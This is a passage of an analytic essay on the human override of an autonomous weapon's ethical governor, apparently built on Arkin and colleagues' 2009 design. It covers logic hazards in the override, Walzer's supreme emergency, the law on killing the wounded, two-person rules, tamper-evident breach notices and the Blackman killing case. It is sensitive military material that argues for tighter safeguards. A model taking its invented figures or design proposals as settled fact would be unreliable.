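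Releasing a shot takes much longer. The operator sees on screen each prohibition the shot appears to break, the reasons, and any expert opinion on similar cases. He can ask for more detail, down to a restatement of the law itself. He must tick off each violation separately to acknowledge that he understands it. Two people must also enter coded authorisations, "ideally the operator and his immediate superior". If the shot still breaks a rule when the operator pulls the trigger, a warning appears, and he has to pull again to fire. After the override, the system notifies higher authorities.

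The two-key requirement adapts a rule from the US Department of Defense's 2007 *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition*, which requires at least two independent messages, in the right order and each produced by a separate action, to fire a weapon. One operator could send both messages, perhaps by arming the weapon and then firing it, and the guide's definition of an authorised "entity" includes a computer. The rule protects mainly against stray signals and accidental operator actions. Arkin and colleagues made it a check on human decisions by requiring the messages to come from two different people. The Department's 2021 revision, *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition*, no longer lists the two-message rule among its design precepts.

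Arkin and colleagues generally recommended against using the power to release fire and thought it might be wise to leave it out, so that the weapon could "only err on the side of not firing". Their prototype covered the briefing before a mission, and they reported no test of the override.

### How a stop could become a release

Arkin and colleagues set out the logic of the override in a table with four rows:

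| Governor's setting | Override | Final permission | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | Off | Do not fire | The weapon holds fire |
| Do not fire | On | Fire | The operator has released a forbidden shot |
| Fire | Off | Fire | The weapon can fire |
| Fire | On | Do not fire | The operator has stopped a permitted shot |

Logicians call this relationship "exclusive or". If "fire" and "on" count as true, the final permission is true when exactly one of the two inputs is true. Switching the override on therefore reverses the governor's decision, whether that was to fire or to hold fire.

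Arkin and colleagues do not discuss what happens if the governor changes its setting while the override is on, but their table implies a serious hazard. Suppose the governor permits a shot at an armed fighter, and the operator uses the override to stop it because he thinks he has seen a child nearby. The override reverses the governor's "fire" setting, so the weapon holds fire. A minute later the fighter drops his rifle and raises his hands. The governor detects the surrender and changes its setting to "do not fire". If the override is still on, it reverses that setting too, and the weapon can fire at a man who has surrendered. Nobody has touched the controls since the operator tried to prevent a shot. He has also released fire alone, although the design requires two people for that.

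This could happen even if the fighter did nothing. The report allows an operator who stops a shot to remove the obligations that called for it. If he removed them all and the governor checked again, it would find no reason to fire and change its setting to "do not fire". The override would then reverse that setting.

The opposite failure could kill friendly soldiers. If two people release fire on a man who looks disabled and he then picks up a rifle, the governor will permit the shot and the override will block it.

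The warning before the second trigger pull might catch some of these mistakes, but only if a person is pulling the trigger. An engineer could also cancel the override whenever the governor's setting changed, though that would cancel a stop that the operator still wanted. The 2007 guide that supplied the two-message rule also requires designers to "prevent hazardous system mode combinations or transitions", and the table does not meet this requirement. The US Department of Defense kept the requirement in 2021.

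Separate signals for stopping and releasing would solve the problem. Let G mean that the governor permits the shot, R that two people have released it, and S that somebody has pressed stop. The rule would then be:

May fire = (G ∨ R) ∧ ¬S

The weapon may fire if the governor permits it (G) or two people have released it, but never while a stop (S) is in force. In the example, G changes from true to false when the fighter surrenders, but S stays true throughout, so the weapon can't fire before or after. Lifting the stop returns the decision to the governor and does not count as a release. A release should cover only one shot at one target and expire quickly. Otherwise, a release to fire on a man with a rifle might still be in force after he has dropped it.

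### Walzer's extreme emergency

Separate signals make the override safer to operate, but they don't justify including R. To justify it, Arkin and colleagues rely on Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars*, where they find four attitudes to the law of war. An army may ignore the law whenever breaking it seems to do more good than harm, obey it less as the army's cause comes to seem more urgent, obey it whatever the consequences, or obey it until faced with an "imminent catastrophe" and only then override it. Arkin and colleagues want the weapon to obey the law whatever the consequences, while people might be able to override the law in a catastrophe.

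Walzer calls such a catastrophe a "supreme emergency". The danger must be both close and horrifying even by the standards of war. His best-known example is Britain early in the Second World War, when a Nazi victory looked possible and the British had few ways to strike back except by bombing. He hesitantly defended bombing German cities then, but not later in the war. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, defends Walzer's doctrine partly because it is "tightly cabined", applying only to a nation that is fighting a just war and faces an imminent and morally disastrous defeat.

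Killing one disabled man could hardly ever prevent a disaster on that scale, because a man who poses an imminent danger is usually not helpless. Suppose the man beside the truck has a device that can launch a missile at a city. If he is reaching for it, he is committing a hostile act, so he is a lawful target and nobody needs to override the law. If he is unconscious, he might wake up and reach for it, but until he does, the danger is not imminent in the way Walzer requires.

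A philosopher could still invent a case that met both conditions, such as a dictator who threatens to destroy a city within the hour unless a commander shoots a wounded prisoner. But a government that decided to give in could find someone to shoot the prisoner, so it would not need an override on every drone. Such a decision would also belong to national leaders. The 2009 report gives the codes to an operator and his immediate superior, who are in no position to judge whether their country is about to be destroyed. They are far more likely to face something like the patrol leader's choice between one helpless man and six of his own soldiers, which is terrible but falls far short of Walzer's threshold.

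In *The supreme emergency of war*, Neu objects that Walzer limits supreme emergencies to political communities that are struggling to survive and have to kill innocent people intentionally. Neu thinks anyone with moral reasons to act in a way that will foreseeably kill innocent people is already in a supreme emergency. This would make such emergencies much more common, since armies often foresee that an attack will kill civilians. But his argument concerns deaths that an attacker foresees without intending them. "Hit him" was an order to kill a particular man, so his argument doesn't obviously support it.

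Primoratz, in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, contrasts Walzer's position with the view that civilian immunity is absolute. A designer doesn't have to settle that dispute, because even Walzer's exception would almost never cover a disabled man. The more relevant concern for the designer is that the enemy would use the exception too. *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* considers whether it might apply neutrally, so that either side could invoke it. Most governments that are losing a war think their defeat would be a catastrophe. An army that gave its officers this override could hardly complain if the enemy did the same, and its own wounded would then be at greater risk.

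Even where Walzer allows an override, he holds that the victims' rights "are still standing at the very moment they are overridden", and that whoever overrides them must bear the guilt, in a passage quoted by Arkin and colleagues. A screen that releases the weapon once two codes are entered could easily give the opposite impression, that the killing has been properly approved.

### No exception in the law

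The law of war has no emergency exception to the ban on killing the wounded. In Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention, the drafters allowed for military needs when they required an army that has to abandon its wounded to the enemy to leave medical staff with them "as far as military considerations permit". They put no such qualification on the ban on killing. Article 46 also forbids reprisals against the wounded, so an army can't kill them even if the enemy has killed its own.

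The plea of necessity failed in the *Peleus* trial. A modern defendant, such as the patrol leader, might do better with the Rome Statute's defence of duress, which can cover someone who acts to avoid a threat of imminent death. But duress only excuses a person for what he did under extreme pressure, and does not entitle an army to equip its weapons in advance for the same act.

The override screen would also make a legal defence much harder. Suppose an operator reads that the target is incapacitated and that the law forbids attacking him, ticks a box to confirm he understands, and fires. If the screen's information was correct, his confirmation is a record of the knowledge that a prosecutor would otherwise have to prove. He couldn't claim he thought the order was lawful, and neither could a superior who had read the same screen and entered the second code. An army has no legitimate use for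 a procedure that soldiers can complete correctly only by committing a war crime.

### Correcting a fact or setting aside the rule

Arkin gave a more persuasive reason for the override in his interview with Communications of the ACM. He said it was meant for cases in which the robot refuses to attack a target and the operator is sure the attack is permitted. That could be a disagreement about the facts, in which the operator accepts the rule but thinks the weapon has misjudged the man.

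Suppose the weapon has classified a man as incapacitated, and a sergeant 50 metres away reports, "He's still firing." If the sergeant is right, the weapon has made a factual mistake and the man is a lawful target. A commander who says, "I know he's helpless, fire anyway," accepts the weapon's classification but wants to set aside the rule against attacking people who are out of the fight.

The 2009 design treats both men the same way. It refers to "perceived" violations, which allows that the software may be mistaken, but the operator can release the shot only by acknowledging each violation and proceeding. The sergeant would have to tick a box about breaking the law when he wasn't breaking it. An investigator who later read the record might not be able to tell his lawful shot from a murder.

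A better design would let people correct the weapon's evidence but not its rules. The sample prohibition for a wounded man had the logical form "TargetIncapacitated AND NOT TargetCommittingHostileAct". If the sergeant reported that the man was firing, the software would mark "TargetCommittingHostileAct" as true. The prohibition would no longer apply, and the governor would run its checks again. It would permit the shot if no other rule forbade it and an obligation called for it. R then disappears from the formula:

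May fire = G ∧ ¬S

Here G is the governor's decision after any corrections. The operator might choose from a short list of statements, such as that the man is firing, is reaching for a weapon, or was never wounded. The operator would have to say who saw this and when. A commander could not answer that the man had been laying bombs or would be back next month, because the list would not include those statements.

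Some corrections should also expire within seconds, because a man who was firing when the sergeant looked may since have passed out, which would make it wrong to attack him.

This design gives commanders most of what they can reasonably ask for. Under the 2021 guide, program offices should ensure that an unmanned system does not allow "subversion of an authorized human command". Refusing to kill a disabled man does not amount to that, even if an officer can't override the refusal, because nobody has authority to order the killing. The US Department of Defense also lists among its concerns a system that carries out orders in an illegal or unethical way. But an officer can fairly demand a way to deal with a machine that has got the facts wrong.

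The obvious weakness is that a commander who wants the wounded man dead can falsely report that the man is still firing, and the weapon may have no way to check. Lying is still harder than waiving the rule, because the commander has to invent a specific event, other people may be watching the same video, and the weapon's recording may later show that the report was false. The designer should let a report from someone with a better view prevail when the sensor data is unclear, but if the sensors clearly show two empty hands, the weapon should hold fire until somebody else confirms the report.

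### What a second approval adds

Asking for confirmation brings back dual authorisation, which requires two people to approve an act before the system carries it out. This is appealing because a second person may notice if the first is angry, careless or mistaken.

Requiring a second person's approval would have added nothing in the Apache case, because two people had already agreed. If the man who gave the order was the pilot's commander, as Arkin believed, he and the pilot were the pair the 2009 report considers ideal for the two keys. The order would have supplied one approval and the pilot's obedience the other. The screen might still have slowed them down, and a few seconds spent reading the rule could have made one of them ask whether the man was armed. The burned man in Iraq was killed even though Staff Sergeant Horne had first discussed the killing with an officer and another sergeant.

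The second person prevents far fewer unlawful shots if he usually defers to the first, as some invented figures show. Suppose that each person, judging alone, wrongly approves 10 per cent of unlawful shots. If they judge independently, both will approve 1 per cent of these shots (0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose that the second person defers to the first 80 per cent of the time and judges independently otherwise. When the first has wrongly approved a shot, the chance that the second does too is 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.1), or 82 per cent. The pair will therefore approve 8.2 per cent of unlawful shots, little better than the 10 per cent that one person would approve alone.

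A second approver also blocks some lawful shots. Suppose that each person approves a lawful shot 90 per cent of the time, and take the invented detector that spared 135 disabled people and 10 active fighters at its moderate setting. If somebody asked to fire on all 145 of them, the average results would be:

| Who approves | Unlawful shots approved | Lawful shots approved | Disabled people exposed (of 135) | Active fighters exposed (of 10) |
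|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 10% | 90% | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| Two people, judging independently | 1% | 81% | 1.4 | 8.1 |
| Two people, one usually deferring | 8.2% | 88.2% | 11.1 | 8.8 |

If the second approver tends to defer to the commander, the override would expose more people who are out of the fight than active fighters to fire. An approver who judges independently would prevent nearly all of the unlawful shots, but also about one in ten lawful ones.

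The operator could also weaken the safeguard by asking someone else when the second person refused. If he could ask three independent approvers in turn, the chance that at least one would wrongly agree would rise from 10 to about 27 per cent. The second person's refusal should therefore be final unless new evidence arrives.

### Two-person rules for nuclear weapons

The American armed forces have long used two-person rules for nuclear weapons. In missile silos, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, launching takes two keys placed too far apart for one person to turn both within a short interval. Most of the rules concern routine work such as maintenance. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires that at least two authorised people normally be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, and that each be able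 to detect an incorrect or unauthorised procedure. The US Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept for Nuclear Explosive Operations* also requires each person to have technical knowledge and be in a position to detect the error.

The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) also requires both people to have passed a reliability programme and completed special training. Two people with only interim certification can't form a team, and a guard who controls entry to a restricted zone can't team up with someone inside it. Team members must immediately report deviations and act to stop anything unauthorised. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) also bars from these teams anyone with "Sigma 14" access, which covers secrets about how someone might set off a weapon without authority. By the same reasoning, an engineer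 who knows how to disable a drone's refusal rule should not be one of the people who approve an override.

These rules are a good model for making sure that the second person is competent and alert, but their purpose is to prevent one person from tampering with a weapon or using it without authority. They do not require two people to agree that using it is right. Under the 2024 instruction, only the President can authorize the use of American nuclear weapons, and the two-person rules apply to those who handle and launch them. A similar rule for drones would stop an operator from attacking a wounded man on his own initiative. It would do much less to prevent an attack under an authentic order from a commander, which the Apache pilot seems to have received.

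Nuclear crews may depart from many safety rules in an emergency, and the US Air Force permits deviations from the two-person concept when people or weapons are in immediate danger. But no emergency allows a crew to use a nuclear weapon without a valid, authenticated order. The rules for drones could make a similar distinction. An emergency might justify accepting a factual correction from one person, but should never justify attacking someone everyone agrees is helpless.

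### Rank, information and time

A second approval can protect against a bad order only if the approver is free to refuse, so he can't be the officer who gave the order or anyone under that officer's command. A legal adviser or an officer in another headquarters would be a better choice, particularly if his promotion did not depend on the people asking for his approval. Arkin and colleagues recommended almost the reverse pairing, but an operator who refused his immediate superior would be in much the same position as Dithmar and Boldt.

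Besides the problem of rank, two people can make the same mistake if they rely on the same information. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure. The US Department of Defense defined a common cause in 2007 as an event or failure that "bypasses or invalidates redundancy or independence". If both approvers watch the same blurred video, a shadow that looks like a rifle can mislead them both, so the 1 per cent figure no longer applies. The second person should have another source if possible, such as a different camera or a soldier who can see the man. He should also see the evidence and give his answer before he learns what the first person decided. He is more likely to look for himself, and less likely to simply agree, if he is asked "What is he doing that makes him a lawful target?" instead of "Approve the strike?"

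The officer elsewhere who reviews the refusal also needs enough time to study the video, and if he doesn't answer, the weapon should keep holding fire. The hardest practical problem is that when a wounded man really is shooting at a patrol, the sergeant can't wait two minutes for that review. The patrol can shoot back with its own weapons, but it may be relying on the drone because it has no clear shot.

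One reasonable compromise is to accept a single eyewitness's correction if he reports that an attack is under way, but require an independent second person for any other correction. Some commanders would falsely report an attack to avoid the delay, so the compromise puts disabled men at some risk to protect soldiers under fire. In the published part of the Apache recording, nobody reported that the man was firing, so under this rule the shot would have had to wait until someone outside that conversation had looked at him and worked out what he was doing.

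## Who must be told when a refusal is overridden?

The weapon's video might expose a commander who falsely reported that a wounded man was firing, but only if investigators know to look, and everyone involved in the shot may have a reason to keep quiet. Under breach notification, the system automatically reports any overridden refusal to people outside the firing chain (those who order, approve and carry out the shot).

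### The 2009 proposal

In the design by Arkin and colleagues, a system that accepts an override must log the event and send a message to legal counsel, "both within the U.S. military and to International Authorities". They did not name the international authorities or explain what those authorities would do with the message. Another passage of their report mentions only "higher authorities", who would review the override later and might be the officers who wanted the shot. When Arkin described the design to Communications of the ACM, he mentioned only military lawyers.

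The message is partly a deterrent. Arkin and colleagues expected an operator to think harder about an override if he knew that possibly illegal force would be reported immediately. That is plausible, but they did not test it. Their report mentions ongoing experiments on whether the responsibility advisor makes users follow the law more closely, but gives no results. In the interview, Arkin said only that the message "hopefully would discourage" illegal attacks.

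The warning could also deter the wrong people. A sergeant whose patrol is under fire might hesitate to correct the weapon's mistake for fear of starting a criminal inquiry, while an officer who wants a man dead can use a weapon that sends no warnings.

### Existing duties to report

Article 87 of Additional Protocol I, as the ICRC summarises it, already requires commanders to prevent grave breaches by their subordinates and, where necessary, to suppress them and report them to the competent authorities. The ICRC counts as a commander anyone responsible for subordinates' conduct, down to a non-commissioned member of the forces with a few people under him.

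Article 49 of the First Geneva Convention requires each state to search for suspects and bring them to trial, but it does not specify how the state should find out about the crime. Neither article requires a government to inform anyone abroad.

American rules are more detailed. The Defense Department issued its first directive on the law of war in 1974, in reaction to My Lai and other atrocities in Vietnam (VanLandingham, 2022, *Directive 2311.01 on the Law of War Program (U.S. Dept. Defense)*). Under the July 2020 version (listed in the Department of Defense's *Other Official Documents Related to the Law of War*), credible information that merits a further look is enough for a commander to report an incident, even if he has not concluded that a violation took place.

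The Department of Defense's *DoDD 2311.01E* (2006), which was in force when Arkin and colleagues were writing, required reports to go up through command channels for eventual transmission to American agencies, allied governments "or other appropriate authorities". Outsiders could learn of an incident, but only after several commanders had passed the report on. The GAO, which audits government departments for Congress, found that the military's Africa Command might not hear of every allegation because it was using outdated definitions of a reportable incident. The Department of Defense Inspector General has recommended procedures for getting reports promptly to the responsible senior commander and to outside organisations, whichever channel the reports come through.

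Criminal law gives commanders a reason to act on what they hear. Under Article 86 of the Protocol, a superior can be punished for a subordinate's breach if he knew of it, or had information from which he should have concluded it, and did not take all feasible measures to prevent or repress it. Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies this principle, called command responsibility, to crimes before the International Criminal Court. A military commander is liable if he knew or should have known that forces under his effective control were committing crimes or about to, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish the crimes or to refer the matter for investigation. The crimes must also have resulted from his failure to control those forces properly.

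An automatic notice would make these rules easier to enforce, because a colonel who has received one can hardly claim he knew nothing. If he ignores it and the same officer orders a similar killing a week later, the colonel may be liable for the second death because he did nothing to prevent it. Once notified, he would still have to preserve the evidence and keep the officer away from the weapon.

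Without an automatic notice, commanders and investigators learn of the killing only if someone who knows about it reports it, usually to his own commander first. That is a serious weakness when the commander ordered the killing or carried it out himself.

### Sergeant Blackman's patrol

On 15 September 2011, in Helmand province, Afghanistan, a British Apache helicopter fired 139 rounds at an insurgent in an open field. The pilot and the others watching thought he could not have survived. Acting Colour Sergeant Alexander Blackman of the Royal Marines led a patrol of about eight men to check, and they found the insurgent badly wounded but alive. The Court of Appeal's *Blackman, R. v* (2017) describes what followed, mostly from a video that Blackman did not know anyone was making.

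The marines had taken the man's rifle, ammunition and a grenade. A camera on a balloon was sending live pictures to headquarters, and Blackman told his men to move the man where headquarters couldn't see what they were doing to him. When one of them offered to shoot the man in the head, Blackman objected that this would be obvious. Another marine suggested pretending to give first aid until the helicopter was behind some trees. After the helicopter had gone, Blackman shot the man in the chest with his pistol. He told the patrol that this "doesn't go anywhere" and that he had just broken the Geneva Convention. The marine with the camera suggested saying the noise was a warning shot, and Blackman radioed that the man was dead.

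A year later, military police found the recording on a computer during an unrelated investigation. It came from a camera on Corporal Watson's helmet, according to the Courts Martial Appeal Court's *Blackman, R. v* (2014). At his trial Blackman claimed he had thought the man was already dead, but the video showed him moving and breathing shortly before the shot. In November 2013 the court martial convicted Blackman of murder and sentenced him to life imprisonment with a minimum of ten years, which the appeal court reduced to eight.

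In March 2017 the Court of Appeal replaced the murder conviction with manslaughter on grounds of diminished responsibility. Psychiatrists had concluded that Blackman had an adjustment disorder at the time of the killing, and the prosecution did not contest the diagnosis. The court found that the disorder had substantially impaired his judgement and self-control. In a separate sentencing judgment, also titled *Blackman, R. v* (2017), it sentenced him to seven years and dismissed him from the service. It held that he still bore substantial responsibility and treated his efforts to avoid witnesses and cover up the evidence as aggravating factors.

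Without the recording there would probably have been no trial. It was powerful evidence of what Blackman did and said, but one psychiatrist, Dr Joseph, told the court that it would be dangerous to assume it accurately reflected his mental state. An autonomous weapon's record would have the same limitation.

The case is mixed evidence about deterrence. Blackman took trouble to avoid the cameras he knew about, so he clearly cared about the risk of being seen, but that risk changed only where and when he killed the man. An officer who used an autonomous weapon would find it harder to avoid being recorded, because the weapon that fired the shot would also record it, but he could still send a patrol instead.

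### Would a comrade have reported it?

Silence of this kind may be common. The Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006) includes the results of anonymous surveys of 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq in 2006. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues give the soldiers' answers in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (2011). Only 44 per cent agreed that they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant. Only 36 per cent would report mistreatment of a non-combatant, and the same share would report a breach of the rules of engagement. When the army surveyed 2,195 soldiers a year later, 41 per cent said they would report an injury or killing.

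The Associated Press gave a higher figure when the Pentagon released the 2006 results. It said that a little more than half of the soldiers, and less than half of the Marines, would report a comrade for killing or wounding an innocent civilian.

The survey measured what soldiers said they would do, and its results don't represent the whole army because officials had chosen the units with the most combat. The question was about innocent non-combatants. Soldiers might well be less willing to report a comrade for killing a wounded man who had been shooting at them that morning, and even less willing if their own commander had ordered it.

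Training seems to make soldiers more willing to report abuse. Warner and colleagues compared random samples of soldiers from one brigade in Iraq before and after sessions in which leaders discussed film clips about battlefield ethics with their troops. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36 per cent of 397 soldiers to 59 per cent of 421. The training may not explain the whole rise, because the second group answered later in a long deployment and the study had no untrained brigade for comparison.

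### Who could receive a notice?

Military lawyers can view and understand secret video, but a lawyer on the commander's staff may depend on him for promotion. An independent military prosecutor or an inspector general would be a better first recipient of the notice. Whether anyone outside the state should also get it depends on what they could do with it.

A weapon's notice that its refusal was overridden could be useful evidence in an enquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, but it could not start one. The commission, a body of fifteen experts set up under Article 90 of Additional Protocol I, enquires into alleged grave breaches and other serious violations. It can do so only if a state requests it and the accused state has accepted its authority, either in advance or for that case. It keeps its findings confidential unless all the parties to the conflict ask it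 to publish them. It did not carry out its first investigation until 2017, after an explosion killed a paramedic on an international monitoring patrol in eastern Ukraine.

The prosecutor of the International Criminal Court can accept information from anyone and, if it provides a reasonable basis, ask the judges for permission to investigate. Unless the UN Security Council refers the situation, the court can generally act only if the crime took place in a state that accepts its jurisdiction or the suspect is a citizen of one. It must also leave a case alone while a state is genuinely dealing with it, so it could not have taken over Blackman's trial from Britain. One killing would seldom be grave enough for the court, though a long series of overrides in the same army might be. American law forbids most official cooperation with the court, so an American drone is unlikely to send reports there.

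The International Committee of the Red Cross usually works in private. If it were told of an override, it could raise the matter with the army concerned and press for an investigation, but it would not normally pass evidence to a court. For that reason, governments may find it the least threatening body to notify, though it might not want to handle automated reports of possible crimes.

### A workable notice

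The system could send its notice in two parts. The first, a short alert, would go to the independent prosecutor as soon as the system accepted the override. It would give the weapon's identity, the time, the rule that caused the refusal, and codes for the people who ordered, approved and entered the override. If a weapon accepts only factual corrections, any correction that allows a shot the weapon had refused should trigger the alert.

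The full record would follow within a day. It should include video from at least a minute before the refusal until after the shot, the weapon's classification of the man, and the certainty of that classification. It should also include the exact order, what was reported to change the classification, and the name of whoever claimed to have seen it. If the operator first asked an approver who said no, the record should show that too. For the man beside the truck, it would contain the words "He's wounded", the order that followed, and any earlier mention of a weapon that the published transcript leaves out.

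Nobody who took part in the shot should be able to delay or cancel the notice. The weapon should save the record before it fires, but it should not wait for a reply, because a patrol under attack can't depend on a distant lawyer to respond in time. If the wounded man's location would give away an operation that is still under way, a senior legal officer outside that command could withhold the location for a fixed period, perhaps thirty days, but should have no power to withhold the alert.

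Engineers can make later tampering detectable with a hash, a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing a single frame of video changes the code, and with a good program nobody can in practice construct a different file with the same code. The program can compute each record's code from that record and the code before it:

hₙ = H(rₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here rₙ is the nth record, H is the hash program and hₙ is the resulting code. Suppose an officer alters the third record after the prosecutor has received h₅. This changes h₃, which changes h₄ and then h₅, so the officer's h₅ no longer matches the prosecutor's.

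The officer could still delete the last record if its code had not yet reached anyone outside, and the shorter chain would look correct. The weapon also needs a counter that can only go up, and it should send the count and the latest code at regular intervals, even if nobody has overridden anything. A missing record or message would then leave a visible gap. These measures cannot show that the camera was pointing the right way, or that the state installed software that records events accurately, so inspectors would have to check the system before the army used it.

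Nobody can override a weapon in flight without some link to it, so a missing communications link is less of a problem than it might seem. The operator's console can save its own copy of the order, the override and any video it has received, which is essential if the drone destroys itself on impact. If the console has no connection to headquarters, it can send the notice when the connection returns, and a notice still missing at a set time after the mission should lead to an inquiry. If a drone has no antenna, the system that prepares it should report, before takeoff, any change that weakens the refusal rule.

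### Objections

A court can use a video without publishing it, which matters because the footage may reveal where troops are and how well a sensor works. The Court of Appeal later recounted that the judge at Blackman's court martial released a transcript of the soundtrack and some stills to the media but withheld the clips. The appeal judges also refused to release the clips because doing so would "significantly endanger" many people, according to Forces News' *Judges*. The court martial still watched them and convicted him largely on that evidence.

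False alarms are harder to avoid. In the invented example, somebody asked to fire on 145 people the weapon had spared. Two approvers who judged independently would release about 9.5 shots on average, of which 1.4 would be unlawful, so about 85 per cent of the notices would concern lawful shots. If the second approver usually deferred to the first, there would be about 20 notices, and more than half would concern unlawful shots. Because so many of the people named may have done nothing wrong, a notice cannot be treated as an accusation. An army could routinely review every override, much as many police forces review every shot an officer fires, and tell soldiers beforehand that an honest mistake about the facts is not a crime.

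An operator might object that the system makes him give evidence against himself. Logging his actions raises little difficulty, because rules against self-incrimination mainly protect people from having to testify. His statement that the man was firing is closer to testimony, but he makes it to get the shot released, before anyone suspects him of wrongdoing. But once he has fired, the system should not demand a written explanation from him, and investigators should give him the usual legal warnings before they question him.

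The most difficult objection is that states won't agree to inform outsiders. No treaty requires them to, and a government that planned to kill prisoners would certainly refuse. As a compromise, other states could keep the records and deposit only their hashes with the ICRC or a neutral government. The hashes would reveal nothing about the man or the weapon, though the outside body might be able to work out how many overrides there had been. If the state later produced a video, the outside body could confirm that nobody had altered it since the deposit. It could not make the state produce the video, so this arrangement is much weaker than an inspection. A government that expected false accusations might still accept it, because the same check could help to clear its soldiers.

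### Who is responsible for the shot?

Arkin and colleagues' rule is that operators accept all responsibility for an override. This is reasonable if it means that operators cannot blame the machine, but it would be wrong if it meant that nobody else was responsible, because one person accepting responsibility does not relieve others of theirs.

Suppose a commander orders the weapon to shoot a man he knows is helpless. An officer elsewhere approves the override and the operator enters it. Both also know the man is helpless. All three can be guilty of the same killing. The commander is liable for ordering it, which is a more direct form of liability than command responsibility for a crime he failed to prevent. The weapon could not fire without the officer's approval, so the officer is at least an accomplice. The operator carried out the killing, and a manifestly unlawful order does not excuse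 him.

If the commander lied and said the man was firing, the operator and the approver may have honestly believed the target was lawful. They would then lack the knowledge that makes the killing a war crime, and the commander would have committed the crime through them. The record of what each of them could see would help to test their account. An approver whose screen clearly showed two empty hands would struggle to persuade a court that he had believed the report.

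An engineer is not usually criminally liable when somebody misuses an override he built. Under the Rome Statute, an accomplice must generally act for the purpose of making the crime easier. An engineer who secretly added a way round the refusal rule so that a unit could kill prisoners would meet that test, but one who copied the 2009 table without noticing that a stop could turn into a release would not. National law might still treat him or his company as negligent, and the state remains responsible under international law for what its forces did with the weapon.

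A notice to a lawyer cannot make any of these killings lawful, because lawfulness depends on whether the man was out of the fight when the attacker fired. The lawyer had no power to approve the shot beforehand, so he cannot approve it afterwards. But an operator who sends many notices and never gets an answer may start to treat them as a kind of permission, so reviewers should answer every notice, including those about lawful shots. Openness is not a defence to the killing, but it may help an operator at sentencing, since the court counted Blackman's concealment against him.
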